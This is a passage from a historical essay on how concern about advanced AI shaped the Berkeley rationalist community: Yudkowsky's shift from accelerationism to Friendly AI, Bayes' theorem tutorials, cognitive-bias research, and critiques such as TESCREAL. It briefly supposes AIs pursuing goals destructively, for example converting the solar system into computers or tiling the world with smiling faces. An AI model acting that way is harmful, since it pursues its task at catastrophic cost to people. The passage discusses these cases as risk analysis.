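# How Concern about Advanced AI Gave Rise to the Berkeley Rationality Movement

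## The people, institutions and ideas involved

The rationalist community is a movement of people who study how human reasoning goes wrong and try to correct their own. It grew up around a few blogs in the late 2000s and became most visible in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a Berkeley nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), began running workshops in 2012. Its members borrow from probability theory, psychology and decision theory. Eliezer Yudkowsky, their most influential early writer, worked professionally on artificial intelligence, particularly on how to keep a machine more capable than its makers from harming them.

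If LessWrong Wiki's *History of Less Wrong* is right, the rationality movement began as a way to train AI safety researchers. By its account, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with the thinking of people on SL4, a mailing list he had created, tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, and withdrew to do AI safety research himself. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he turned to teaching the reasoning skills he thought the research required, hoping to find and train other researchers.

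But this is the community's own account of one man's motive, and it cannot explain why other people wrote for the blogs, read them or signed up for workshops. The blogger nameandnature (2008), who had been working through the archives of Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky then wrote, described the blog's purpose as self-help and social change. AI may have been why Yudkowsky taught and why an institute paid him, even if most of his readers wanted something else.

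### People and institutions

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, at first to speed up the development of AI, which he later came to fear, and worked there as a research fellow. The institute's donors were in effect also paying for his lessons in probability. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*, a web tutorial he wrote in 2003 and later revised, told readers that the institute supported his work and asked those who found his pages on rationality useful to donate to it.

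Robin Hanson, who started Overcoming Bias, is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. The author biography on Google Play's *Robin Hanson* page lists degrees in physics, philosophy and social science, nine years of AI research at Lockheed and NASA, and work since 1988 on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices are used as probability estimates. So he knew AI well, but he doesn't mention it when explaining how he came to blog. In a short autobiography, Hanson recalls that senators denounced one of his market projects in 2003, that the fuss helped him win tenure in 2005, and that tenure freed him to pursue varied interests and start the blog. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how advanced AI would arrive, and the institute later published their exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

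Anna Salamon organised the group's early training in person and then founded CFAR with Julia Galef, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch. Galef was CFAR's president until 2016, when Salamon took over, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Galef also wrote the book *The Scout Mindset*, which contrasts people who look for evidence that would correct their beliefs with people who look for evidence that confirms them. CFAR's *Mission* gives Smith's first name as Valentine. It also lists AI, between bioengineered weapons and climate change, as one of several problems that human intelligence will create in the coming century.

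These people worked through four organisations, which followed one another in a fairly direct line:

- July 2000: Yudkowsky co-founds the Singularity Institute, with money from Brian and Sabine Atkins. It begins operating in Silicon Valley in 2005.
- November 2006: Hanson starts Overcoming Bias as a group blog, with Yudkowsky as the other main writer.
- Early 2009: Yudkowsky leaves to found Less Wrong, a blog to which any member of its community can contribute. His old essays are its first content.
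- 2012: Salamon, Galef, Smith and Critch found CFAR as a spin-off of the Singularity Institute.
- January 2013: The Singularity Institute, having sold its name, becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
- 2015: MIRI publishes Yudkowsky's essays of 2006 to 2009, which readers call the Sequences, as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

The first post on Overcoming Bias seems to date from 20 November 2006, according to the *Timeline of the rationality community*. For Less Wrong, contributors to the EA Forum give early March 2009 and LessWrong's *history of less wrong* gives February, but the difference does not affect the argument.

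People already interested in AI were present from the start, and were far more common than one would expect by chance on a blog about wishful thinking. Overcoming Bias was linked to Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and its first contributors included the philosopher Nick Bostrom as well as Hanson and Yudkowsky. A blogger who reported the launch that week, in *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), called this circle "transhumanist", meaning people who want to use technology to extend human abilities. Yudkowsky also drew some of Less Wrong's first users from SL4, whose members discussed superintelligent machines and threats to human survival. Yet the stated theme of Overcoming Bias was general, and according to its *About* page, the contributors wanted to bring beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and the bias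 of thinking they had already corrected for these.

### The vocabulary of the worry and of the remedy

People in this history use "AI risk" to mean the possibility that AI systems more capable than humans will cause human extinction or permanent loss of human control. "Existential risk" is the wider term for human extinction, or the permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, from any cause, including a pandemic.

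Much of the early worry came from the intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good put forward in 1965. If people built a machine good enough at designing machines to improve itself, the improved version would be a better designer and could improve itself further, and so on. If each round came quickly and the gains did not shrink, the machine could soon be far more intelligent than any person. From about 2001 Yudkowsky used the name Friendly AI for a self-improving AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. The second condition matters because a machine that can rewrite itself might also change its goals.

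The remedy has its own vocabulary, most of it from psychology. A cognitive bias is a systematic, repeatable error in human judgement. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many people or attempts, but biases do not. Yudkowsky's *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* gives an example from a 1966 experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards. They showed people a random series of cards, 70% blue and 30% red, and asked them to guess each card before it appeared. People guessed blue about 70% of the time, as if copying the pattern of the series. That strategy is right on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the cards, while guessing blue every time is right on 70%. Even when the experimenters paid a nickel for each correct guess, people chose blue only about 76% of the time.

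*What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives two standards by which such behaviour can be called a mistake. Epistemic rationality means systematically improving the accuracy of one's beliefs, which Yudkowsky compares to drawing a map that matches the territory. Instrumental rationality means systematically achieving one's values by choosing the actions that best serve them. Probability theory is the test for beliefs, and decision theory is the test for actions. For instance, people who read a description of a man called Bill may rate "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz" as more likely than "Bill plays jazz". This cannot be right, because every accountant who plays jazz is a jazz player. In general, P(A) ≥ P(A and B) for any A and B.

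Neither definition specifies what goals a person should have. Both apply equally well to someone who uses better reasoning to cure malaria, get rich or worry about AI. If the movement led people towards AI, something other than its idea of rationality must have been the cause.

### Bayes' theorem

Yudkowsky tried to teach Bayes' theorem on SL4 as a rule for changing one's mind. The theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis once a piece of evidence is known. His tutorial introduces it through breast cancer screening.

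Of women aged forty who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of the women who have it, and wrongly flags 9.6% of those who do not. A woman tests positive. How likely is she to have cancer? Imagine 10,000 such women:

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 950 | 8,950 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,030 | 8,970 | 10,000 |

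The woman is one of 1,030 with a positive result, 80 of whom have cancer, so her chance of having it is 80 / 1,030, or about 7.8%. Most of the positive results come from healthy women because far more of the women tested are healthy.

The theorem is the same calculation in general form. P(H|E) stands for the probability of H given E:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / [P(H) × P(E|H) + P(not H) × P(E|not H)]

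With the screening figures, this becomes (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103, again about 7.8%. Statisticians call the 1% the prior probability and the 7.8% the posterior.

Drawing on several published studies, Yudkowsky reports that only about 15% of doctors solve this problem correctly. Most estimate the chance of cancer at between 70% and 80%, apparently because they confuse the probability of a positive result given cancer with the probability of cancer given a positive result. When the problem uses counts of women instead of percentages, 46% get it right. Yudkowsky also repeats the claim that people find Bayesian reasoning hard to learn and soon forget it once the tutoring stops.

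Bayes' theorem looked like a model of good thinking in general because nothing in the formula is specific to medicine. If knowledge consists of beliefs held with varying probability and never complete certainty, then learning anything means moving from a prior to a posterior, and the theorem determines how far to move. In the later abridgement, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*, Yudkowsky writes that the theorem limits what anyone can learn from a piece of evidence, much as thermodynamics limits the work an engine can get from a difference in temperature. He adds that cognitive scientists use "Bayesian reasoner" to mean a rational mind.

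Several habits of thought follow from the formula. One is to judge evidence by how much more often it turns up when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. A positive mammogram is informative because it is 8.33 times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it (80% against 9.6%). If the test also flagged 80% of healthy women, a positive result would leave the estimated chance of cancer at 1%. People who ask only whether the facts fit their theory overlook how likely those facts would be if the theory were false.

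Several pieces of evidence can also be combined by multiplication. The odds of cancer before the test are 1 to 99, and a positive mammogram multiplies them by 8.33. If a second, independent test detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, a positive result multiplies the odds by 18. Together, the two positive results raise the odds to about 150 to 99, a probability of 60%, though neither is decisive alone.

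A test that could raise one's confidence in a belief must also be able to lower it, so a believer cannot count every outcome as support. In the table, a negative result lowers the chance of cancer from 1% to about 0.2% (20 out of 8,970). The probabilities after a positive and a negative result, weighted by how often each result occurs, average to the original 1%. Yudkowsky uses this to give a Bayesian account of the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. On his reading, refutation and confirmation are both matters of degree. A failed prediction counts heavily against a theory, and a successful one counts modestly for it, since rival theories may have predicted the same thing.

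Beliefs treated as probabilities can also be scored. Someone is well calibrated if about nine in ten of the things they call 90% certain turn out true. For single predictions, Yudkowsky favours a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that the person gave to what actually happened, because multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms. A forecaster who gives 60% to one event and then 25% to the next has given 15% to the pair, and the total score should be the same whether this counts as one prediction or two. In base ten, a person who gave 10% to the true outcome scores −1, one who gave 1% scores −2, and one who declared it impossible has no finite score. He concedes that not all Bayesian researchers would accept everything he builds on these foundations.

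Yudkowsky says the model's full calculation is intractable for most real problems, and he gives this as the reason for having a whole website about rationality when the axioms would fit on one page. People need workable habits that approximate the calculation, and finding these is as much a matter of psychology as of mathematics. Yudkowsky also insists that priors are right or wrong and that people can check them against the world. In the screening case, clinicians can do this by counting how many women have cancer. In 2006 there were no past cases of machines more capable than people to count, so anyone who applied the theorem to AI risk had to supply the numbers by judgement.

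## 1996 to 2005: From speeding up machine intelligence to fearing it

### The Extropians and the promise of greater minds

Yudkowsky had given such numbers ten years earlier, when he was seventeen and more optimistic. In November 1996 he wrote to a man whom *Fortune* magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology, the proposed manufacture of objects molecule by molecule. He told the man in *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that human history would end in less than thirty years, and he meant this as good news. He expected the Singularity, the point at which minds greater than human take over technological progress, around 2025.

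He wrote that computers of the day managed 10^12 operations a second, that the human brain needed about 10^17, and that computers doubled in power every eighteen months. At that rate, computers would make up the factor of 100,000 in 16.6 doublings, or about 25 years. From then on they would do the research themselves, and every doubling would also double the speed at which they worked. The next doubling would take eighteen months, the one after it nine, then four and a half, and so on. These times add up to three years, so three years after computers match human researchers, their power "goes to infinity". Counting from late 1996, that would happen in late 2024.

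Yudkowsky conceded that the argument was totally implausible as it stood, because bacteria doubling in a dish do not outweigh the world in four days. But he mentioned no danger, and wrote that people would redesign their minds, do away with pain and think millions of times faster.

The message survives in the archive of the Extropians' mailing list, to which he subscribed. The Extropians were transhumanists, many of them libertarians, who had gathered around Max More and Tom Morrow's magazine *Extropy* from 1988. Yudkowsky was impatient even by their standards. In *"Cyberpower" and futurism in Forbes magazine*, he complained that visions of a nanotechnological utopia weren't wild enough and attracted people who would sip coffee and plan the revolution without doing anything.

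The historian McCray (2012) traces this kind of enthusiasm to California in the 1970s. Governor Jerry Brown told the state assembly in 1976 that an era of limits was beginning, and enthusiasts answered with plans for space colonies, nanotechnology and life extension. Yudkowsky encountered the same dispute at age nine in *A Step Farther Out*, Jerry Pournelle's reply to predictions that the Earth would run out of resources. In *Raised in Technophilia*, one of a series of autobiographical essays he published in 2008, he recalls growing up with the clear idea that scientists and engineers were the good side and that the bad side was the sort of people who had once opposed vaccination and steam engines. When someone remarked that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of seeking applause or wanting to get a technology banned.

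He was just as partisan about intelligence. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls his parents telling him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence, usually when they were doing something he thought foolish. He decided that people who played down intelligence did not understand it. When he came across the intelligence explosion in 1996, he knew at once that he would spend his life bringing it about. Then someone asked how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, since clever people are not always good. He thought the answer was obvious. He had worked out his own ethics with his intelligence, and nobody could explain the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard puzzle about cooperation, to a chimpanzee. He concluded that a mind far more intelligent than a person would also be far more moral.

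The comparison with the chimpanzee shows at most that an animal needs some intelligence to reason about ethics, not that more intelligence always brings better conduct. Yudkowsky could move from the first claim to the second partly because he refused to define intelligence. As he explains in *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he had seen AI researchers define it narrowly, for example as logical reasoning, build a simple program that met the definition, and announce that they had built intelligence. His refusal kept him from making the same mistake, but it also let him credit intelligence with anything he admired.

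Yudkowsky also argued that building a superintelligence would do no harm even if he was wrong about morality. If moral value exists, he reasoned, a superintelligence will probably discover it. If it doesn't, a world where the machine kills everyone is no worse than this one. But a machine might discover everything there is to know about morality and still not care. He had also left out the possibility that things matter to people without mattering to every sufficiently intelligent mind.

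### The Singularity Institute and *Creating Friendly AI*

The Singularity Institute began in 2000 as an attempt to act on this belief. By his own account, Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligence of any kind as fast as possible. In 1999 he had imagined a Manhattan Project for AI whose programmers would share all their code and try every approach at once, and the institute was to start programming as soon as it had the money. The words "for Artificial Intelligence" in its name reflected a choice of AI over other routes to the Singularity. In a December 2002 message that a reader later quoted to him, Yudkowsky said he would gladly see others try to enhance human intelligence instead, but he thought this would take at least a hundred million dollars a year and some way around American drug regulation.

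In 2001 Yudkowsky created SL4, a mailing list where he later tried to teach Bayes' theorem. The name stands for "shock level four". He had ranked ideas about the future by how much they disturb people, from present-day technology at level zero to the Singularity at level four, and he wanted a list for people who no longer found the Singularity shocking.

By then he had begun to think about what a superintelligence would want. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length document that the institute published that June, sets out how to design a Friendly AI. It assumes that an intelligence explosion is possible. A designer therefore can't rely on the AI staying less intelligent than people, or on its believing something false, because both precautions would fail as the AI improved. Yudkowsky also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

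A list of rules would not work either, since the right action depends on facts that the programmers may have wrong. Yudkowsky imagines a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. An AI directing the traffic should therefore share that aim and find out for itself which side is safer. He goes much further and claims that a perfect Friendly AI would do the right thing even if one programmer had been wrong about what it was, and that a "truly perfect" one would do it even if all of them had been wrong.

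Yudkowsky considers an objection that people still put to AI developers. A sceptic imagines asking an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI kills everyone by converting the solar system into computers to work on it. Yudkowsky replies that the story alarms us only because we all recognise the result as unfriendly. If designers could build an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements, they might not need to compromise. But the AI in the story could understand that people would object and still not care. The designers would also have to make it care, a requirement his thinking had overlooked since 1996.

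### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Most of what anyone knows about the change comes from Yudkowsky's essays of 2008, which are not neutral evidence. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, an index to the series, Yudkowsky (2017) presents them as an illustration of the dynamics of irrational belief, using himself as the example, so he had reason to choose memories that made the point. He also calls his younger selves "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001", which makes the stages look neater than they can have been. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he admits that he can't bear to reread his old writing, that people who were there have already corrected him once, and that he is unsure of the order of events.

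Yudkowsky's first doubt concerned nanotechnology rather than AI. In 1997 or 1998, as he recalls it, other technophiles were arguing that people could easily defend themselves against hostile nanomachines, for instance with walls of diamond. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and that programmers could not even secure computer networks, where they control every one and zero. By the end of the debate he had noticed that technology could wipe out intelligent life, and he told himself that he must have been avoiding the thought. He then concluded that AI had to come before nanotechnology, which gave him a new reason to follow his existing plan of pursuing AI as fast as possible.

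Yudkowsky's doubt about AI began around 2000 with the question of what a superintelligence would do if there were no moral truth for it to find. He had assumed that nothing would be lost in that case. Now he began to design a fallback, in which the AI would take its morality from people in the unlikely event that life turned out to be meaningless. Friendly AI entered his plans as this fallback, which let him put the chance that he had been wrong at 10%, and later at 20%, without giving up his original belief.

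Yudkowsky hardly changed his plan as he revised the probability of disaster, although probabilities are supposed to guide actions. On the surface, he was behaving like a good Bayesian, making small revisions as the evidence came in. But a 10% chance that the machine would kill all six billion people then alive comes to 600 million expected deaths, which ought to have stopped any project. He gave up only the plan for volunteers to write self-modifying programs in the open. He was still in a hurry, still committed to sharing information, and still argued against regulation. He now thinks one large admission of error would have served him better than many small ones, because each small one gave him time to repair the old plan.

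*Creating Friendly AI* supports part of this. Its table of contents marks regulation and "relinquishment" (giving up a dangerous technology) with minus signs and selective support for research with a plus sign, as one would expect from someone still defending progress against its critics. But Yudkowsky was less complacent in 2001 than his later essays suggest. He wrote that failure could have arbitrarily large negative consequences and that the future of humanity was at stake. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he accounts for this by saying that he had accepted the possibility of failure without feeling it, much as a teenager who doesn't wear a seat belt knows that cars kill people. He may be right, but no document could confirm what he felt.

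He says he gave up the defence because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The plot depended on a physical effect that made certain outcomes happen by constraining whatever led up to them, without any thought or evolution. He had been treating human intelligence and natural selection as opposites, but with a third case to compare, he saw that each steers the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process.

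The notion undid his early belief because it contains no morality. In its simplest form, such a process uses a model to predict the outcome of each action, scores the outcomes with a rule called a utility function, and takes the action with the best score. A better model makes the process more powerful but doesn't change the utility function, so a machine could become vastly more intelligent and still pursue whatever its makers had written down, however pointless. Looking again at the AI he had designed in 1997, he concluded that it would have destroyed humanity and filled its part of the universe with generic tools, such as computers without programs to run.

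Readers soon argued over how widely the idea applied. A commenter called Roko objected that not every mind maximises a utility function, citing a machine that forever switches the world between two states, A and B. No scoring of A and B explains its behaviour, since it keeps leaving whichever state scores higher. Another commenter answered that one could score whole histories instead, with 1 for endless alternation and 0 for everything else. Roko replied that by this method anything maximises something, so the description is trivial. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers of this kind but kept the insight, because it did not depend on every mind being one. If even one possible design combines great intelligence with a worthless goal, superintelligence does not guarantee morality. A story about a plot device cannot establish whether the machines people actually build will resemble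 that design.

The date of Yudkowsky's change of heart is uncertain. He puts it in late 2002, whereas LessWrong Wiki's *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* puts it in 2003, and one reader of the essays remembered most of it happening about a year earlier than Yudkowsky did. His December 2002 message about enhancing human intelligence ends by warning that Moore's Law, the steady doubling of computing power, "goes on ticking". The reader who quoted it could not tell whether he wrote it before or after the change, though it sounds as if he was still in a hurry. On his website, Yudkowsky asks visitors to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and he has called 2002 and 2003 "an iffy call".

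In May 2004, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his theory of what a Friendly AI should aim at in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He now proposed, roughly, that it should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. He was still revising his ideas quickly, and joked that the text would be current until late June, when he planned to have an unexpected insight, then added that it had taken two days. But he was now trying to work out, before anyone built a superintelligence, what it should do, which had seemed unnecessary to him in 1996.

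### The lesson, and the first teaching essays

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky writes that it would have been vain to say he had almost destroyed the world, but that saying he had no working program would have let him off too lightly, because he had intended to build one. The danger was nonetheless hypothetical, since nobody in 1997 knew how to write such a program, and by his own later account his design was hardly coherent enough to have consequences.

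The lesson depends less on his program than on his reasoning, which he thinks was well above average. In 1998 he already knew that a hypothesis must be testable and that people shouldn't invent reasons for what they want to believe. He calls this "Traditional Rationality", the sort of thing one picks up from the physicist Richard Feynman, and he had followed its rules quite conscientiously. When he decided that the brain must exploit quantum gravity, he made sure the theory gave a prediction that neurologists could test, and he was still wrong. If someone like that could spend six years on a plan to build a machine that would kill everyone, being clever and knowing the usual rules was not enough protection. He dates the start of his "training as a rationalist" to the moment he saw this.

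It gave Yudkowsky a demanding idea of who should work on AI. They should be willing to say "I'm not ready to write code", even though other researchers will think less of them for it. They should also refuse to treat ignorance as a reason for hope. When he told people with AI projects that only a very small fraction of possible designs would be safe, they asked how he could be sure that theirs was not one of them. *My Bayesian Enlightenment* adds a standard of proof, which he took from the physicist E. T. Jaynes's book on probability. Jaynes would work a problem by several legitimate methods, get the same answer each time, and then find the illegitimate step in everyone else's work. Yudkowsky wanted to understand his own subject well enough to see why a design had to be as it was, and he no longer accepted "I don't see why this would fail" as good enough.

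Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, thought this was risky. In a comment on the essays, he argued that people who try to make AI safe without a concrete design will miss important things and take so long that someone else builds a powerful AI first. Another reader answered that there is no point in finishing sooner unless you know the plan will lead to a good outcome. That is a fair reply for a single builder, but other builders will carry on regardless. Given Yudkowsky's view of them, this was a reason to improve other people's reasoning as well as his own.

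His first attempts were the web tutorial on Bayes' theorem of 2003 and *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* of 2005, both written after the break. They fit the story, but he had other reasons to care about the subject. He says he was a Bayesian by temperament before he knew the word, and he illustrates this with a puzzle whose answer depends on how the listener got the evidence as well as on its content. A mathematician with two children remarks that at least one of them is a boy. What is the chance that both are? She chose what to say, so if she had one boy and one girl, she might have mentioned the girl instead. Suppose such parents mention the boy half the time. Two boys (probability 1/4) always lead to the remark, and a mixed pair (probability 1/2) leads to it half the time, which contributes another 1/4. The chance of two boys is therefore 1/2. Many people say 1/3, because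 three of the four equally likely combinations include a boy and one of those three is two boys. That would be right if someone had asked her whether she had a boy.

Yudkowsky came to the psychology partly by accident. He found a web page about behavioural economics that mentioned some experiments on bias, and they surprised him so much that he asked its author whether they were real. The author sent him a 1973 paper by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Yudkowsky said he would do without the standard book on the subject because it was not online, so an acquaintance, Emil Gilliam, bought him a copy. Gilliam also thought Yudkowsky's ideas about AI stuck too closely to the human mind. Yudkowsky isn't sure whether he read Jaynes before or after he saw his mistake. The order of events therefore does not prove that fear of AI made him a student of rationality, although that fear seems to have changed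 what he thought the study was for. One reader of the essays guessed that the blog itself was his project for enhancing human intelligence. Yudkowsky had denied a similar suggestion from another reader six weeks earlier.

Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) suggests a less flattering reading of the episode. After going through the old material, Garfinkel had the impression that a dramatic and confident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky at every stage. The older beliefs had turned out wrong, and Garfinkel thought the unsettled ones looked overconfident too. On this reading, Yudkowsky changed his conclusion in 2002 but kept his habit of certainty. The forecast for 2025 supports Garfinkel's view. The essays do not refute it, because a person can recognise one error and make another of the same kind. But a poor record does not show that the later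 fear was mistaken, since the case against automatic morality does not rest on forecasts.

### The TESCREAL criticism

Other critics focus less on Yudkowsky's record than on the movements he came from. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat rationalism as one of seven related ideologies whose initials form the word TESCREAL. The others are transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the wish to bring about the Singularity), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through the universe), effective altruism (the attempt to do as much good as possible with given resources) and longtermism (the view that the distant future should weigh heavily in present choices). Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics, the programme of improving the human stock by controlling who had children. They argue that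 the ideologies' vision of utopia drives the race to build AI with general abilities, and that developers should instead make systems for well-defined purposes, which engineers can test.

Before the acronym existed, the blogger Dale Carrico had already grouped Extropians, Singularitarians and transhumanists together in *Using Technology to Deepen Democracy* (2007). He described them as movements with an unusual number of reactionaries and authoritarians, and insisted that the problem was not limited to a few individuals. Some people inside the movements conceded part of this. The text includes a list of complaints about transhumanists with replies in brackets. One complaint was that libertarian dogmatism pervaded the community because of the Extropians' historical role. The reply was that such ideologues were indeed common and frustrating. Another complaint was that AI developers such as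 Ben Goertzel had made extreme claims for years. The reply was that this seems correct, though everyone should keep wide error bars.

Much of this is sound as a history of who knew whom. Yudkowsky came to AI through the Extropians and the literature around them, and Hanson and Bostrom took part in the same discussions years before they wrote for Overcoming Bias. *Creating Friendly AI* opens with praise from Goertzel and K. Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of nanotechnology. These connections help explain why a small circle took the intelligence explosion seriously when most AI researchers ignored it, and why there was an institute that would pay someone to write about probability.

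The link to eugenics is harder to judge. Yudkowsky wanted to raise human intelligence, which he called the unfairest of the cards that people are dealt. But he recalls wanting to raise everybody's, and writing as a teenager that the strong exist to serve the weak and can only do so by making them equally strong. One can find this naive, or object to ranking people by intelligence at all, but it is not a plan to decide who may have children. Gebru and Torres can reply that their argument concerns attitudes as well as methods, and that a movement that values people for their intelligence has kept something of eugenics. To show this of the rationalists, they would need evidence of what rationalists believed after 2006, not just of what the Extropians discussed in 1996.

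James Hughes, a sociologist and left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh made a broader objection in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023), written while the label was spreading and before the paper came out. They argue that the label lumps together people with opposed politics, and that hopes of improving human beings through technology have a long history on the left. Yudkowsky's change of mind raises a similar difficulty. In 2000 he wanted a superintelligence as soon as possible, and within about three years he thought that building one without knowing how to make it safe would kill everyone. He had the same friends and much the same vocabulary before and after, so a genealogy that groups his earlier and later views together doesn't show which of them a later reader would adopt.

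## 2006: The argument that judging AI risk requires better reasoning

On 4 June 2006 Yudkowsky sent drafts of two chapters to SL4, the Extropians' list and several others. The chapters were for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković that came out in July 2008. In his covering email, *Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he called one chapter an introduction to the experimental psychology of human error and the other the new standard introduction to Friendly AI. He asked people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to the latter, and advised anyone who planned to read both chapters to read the psychology chapter first.

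The psychology came first because Yudkowsky expected that if the world ended, it would be by accident. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), he reasons that hardly anyone would destroy the world on purpose, since even greedy or reckless people need it for their own ends. In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) writes that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. Researchers who might hold back if they knew they couldn't make an AI friendly will switch it on if they wrongly believe they have succeeded. If the catastrophe starts with a false belief, studying AI risk includes studying how people come to hold false beliefs.

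One of Yudkowsky's examples was the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who in 2001 had proposed that superintelligent machines should recognise expressions of human happiness and value them. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might satisfy that goal by producing vast numbers of tiny smiling faces. When Hibbard protested, Yudkowsky (2006) replied, under the same heading, *Two draft papers*, that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes but Hibbard had published his.

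### The argument in steps

Neither chapter sets out the whole argument in one place, but together they contain these steps:

1. An AI catastrophe has no precedent from which people could learn.
2. Without records or feedback, people judge by mental shortcuts.
3. These shortcuts go wrong in ways that psychologists have measured.
4. Training can reduce the errors.
5. Training in reasoning will therefore help people judge AI risk.

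The first step of Yudkowsky's argument was hard to dispute in 2006. Astronomers can estimate how often asteroids strike, and physicists can sometimes rule out an imagined disaster by calculating from a well-tested theory, but nobody could assess AI in either way. Yudkowsky adds that this makes AI more worrying. That conclusion is hasty, because missing evidence makes an estimate less certain without making it higher.

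For the second step, Yudkowsky relies on experiments in which biases grew stronger when people were hurried, distracted or short of information. Caring about the answer does not remove these biases. When experimenters in China offered people the equivalent of three months' salary, the bias remained. He concludes that people do not become smarter just because the survival of humankind is at stake.

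The fourth step has the least evidence to support it. The best evidence in the chapter comes from Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, who asked people for a range that they were 98% sure contained the answer to a factual question. The answer should fall outside such a range 2% of the time. In one group, it fell outside 34% of the time before training and 19% afterwards, a large improvement that still left people far too confident. The training included scoring their first answers, which isn't possible for predictions about the end of the world.

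Other experiments in the chapter suggest that warning people about a bias doesn't help. In one, subjects read about a city that had decided not to hire a watchman for a drawbridge, and judged whether a flood had been likely enough to require precautions. Among those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought so, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had followed. A third group knew about the flood but was told not to let that affect their judgment, and 56% of them still thought so. It was still unknown whether a course would work better than a warning, and CFAR began to measure this only years later.

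Even if training worked, it would not replace knowledge of the subject. Yudkowsky doubts that a scholar of biases who can't read equations could check the work of physicists who know nothing about biases, and he wants one person to have both skills. He complains that when he took up AI, nobody told him he needed to study human error. "There should be a curriculum for people like ourselves", he writes, meaning people who study existential risks. He would soon be writing for a far larger audience.

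### Biases in judging how likely a disaster is

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut that psychologists call availability. More English words have R as their third letter than begin with R, but most people guess the opposite, apparently because words are easier to recall by their first letter. The same habit affects judgements of danger. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people how many deaths various causes produce. Their subjects overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones, and thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which in fact killed sixteen times as many. Researchers later compared such errors with the space that two newspapers gave to each cause of death, and found correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

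Yudkowsky infers that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. He compares them to residents of flood plains, who treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. The published version, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), adds a footnote on a volcanic eruption about 75,000 years ago that may have left only a few thousand people alive, though nobody remembers that near-extinction either.

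Availability could just as well push the estimate up. The newspaper study shows that people exaggerate dramatic dangers they often hear about, and by 2006 most people had heard of killer robots. Yudkowsky himself complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. He calls this "generalization from fictional evidence", a mixture of availability and anchoring (the tendency to stay too close to the first number or idea one meets). The experiments do not show whether the lack of real examples or the supply of fictional ones affects beliefs about AI more.

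The conjunction fallacy, the mistake people make about Bill the jazz-playing accountant, bears more directly on predictions. Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice, and asked 88 students to rank eight statements about her by probability. Of the students, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Professional forecasters made the same error about world affairs. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave higher estimates for the chance of both that break and a Russian invasion of Poland.

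A well-told story about the future is therefore likely to sound more probable than it is. Suppose someone predicts that researchers will build a machine as capable as themselves, that it will be able to improve itself, that it will do so quickly, that it will get far ahead of its rivals, that its goals will be harmful, that nobody will notice in time, and that nobody will then be able to stop it. Let each step have an 80% chance, given the ones before it. The whole story has a probability of

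0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

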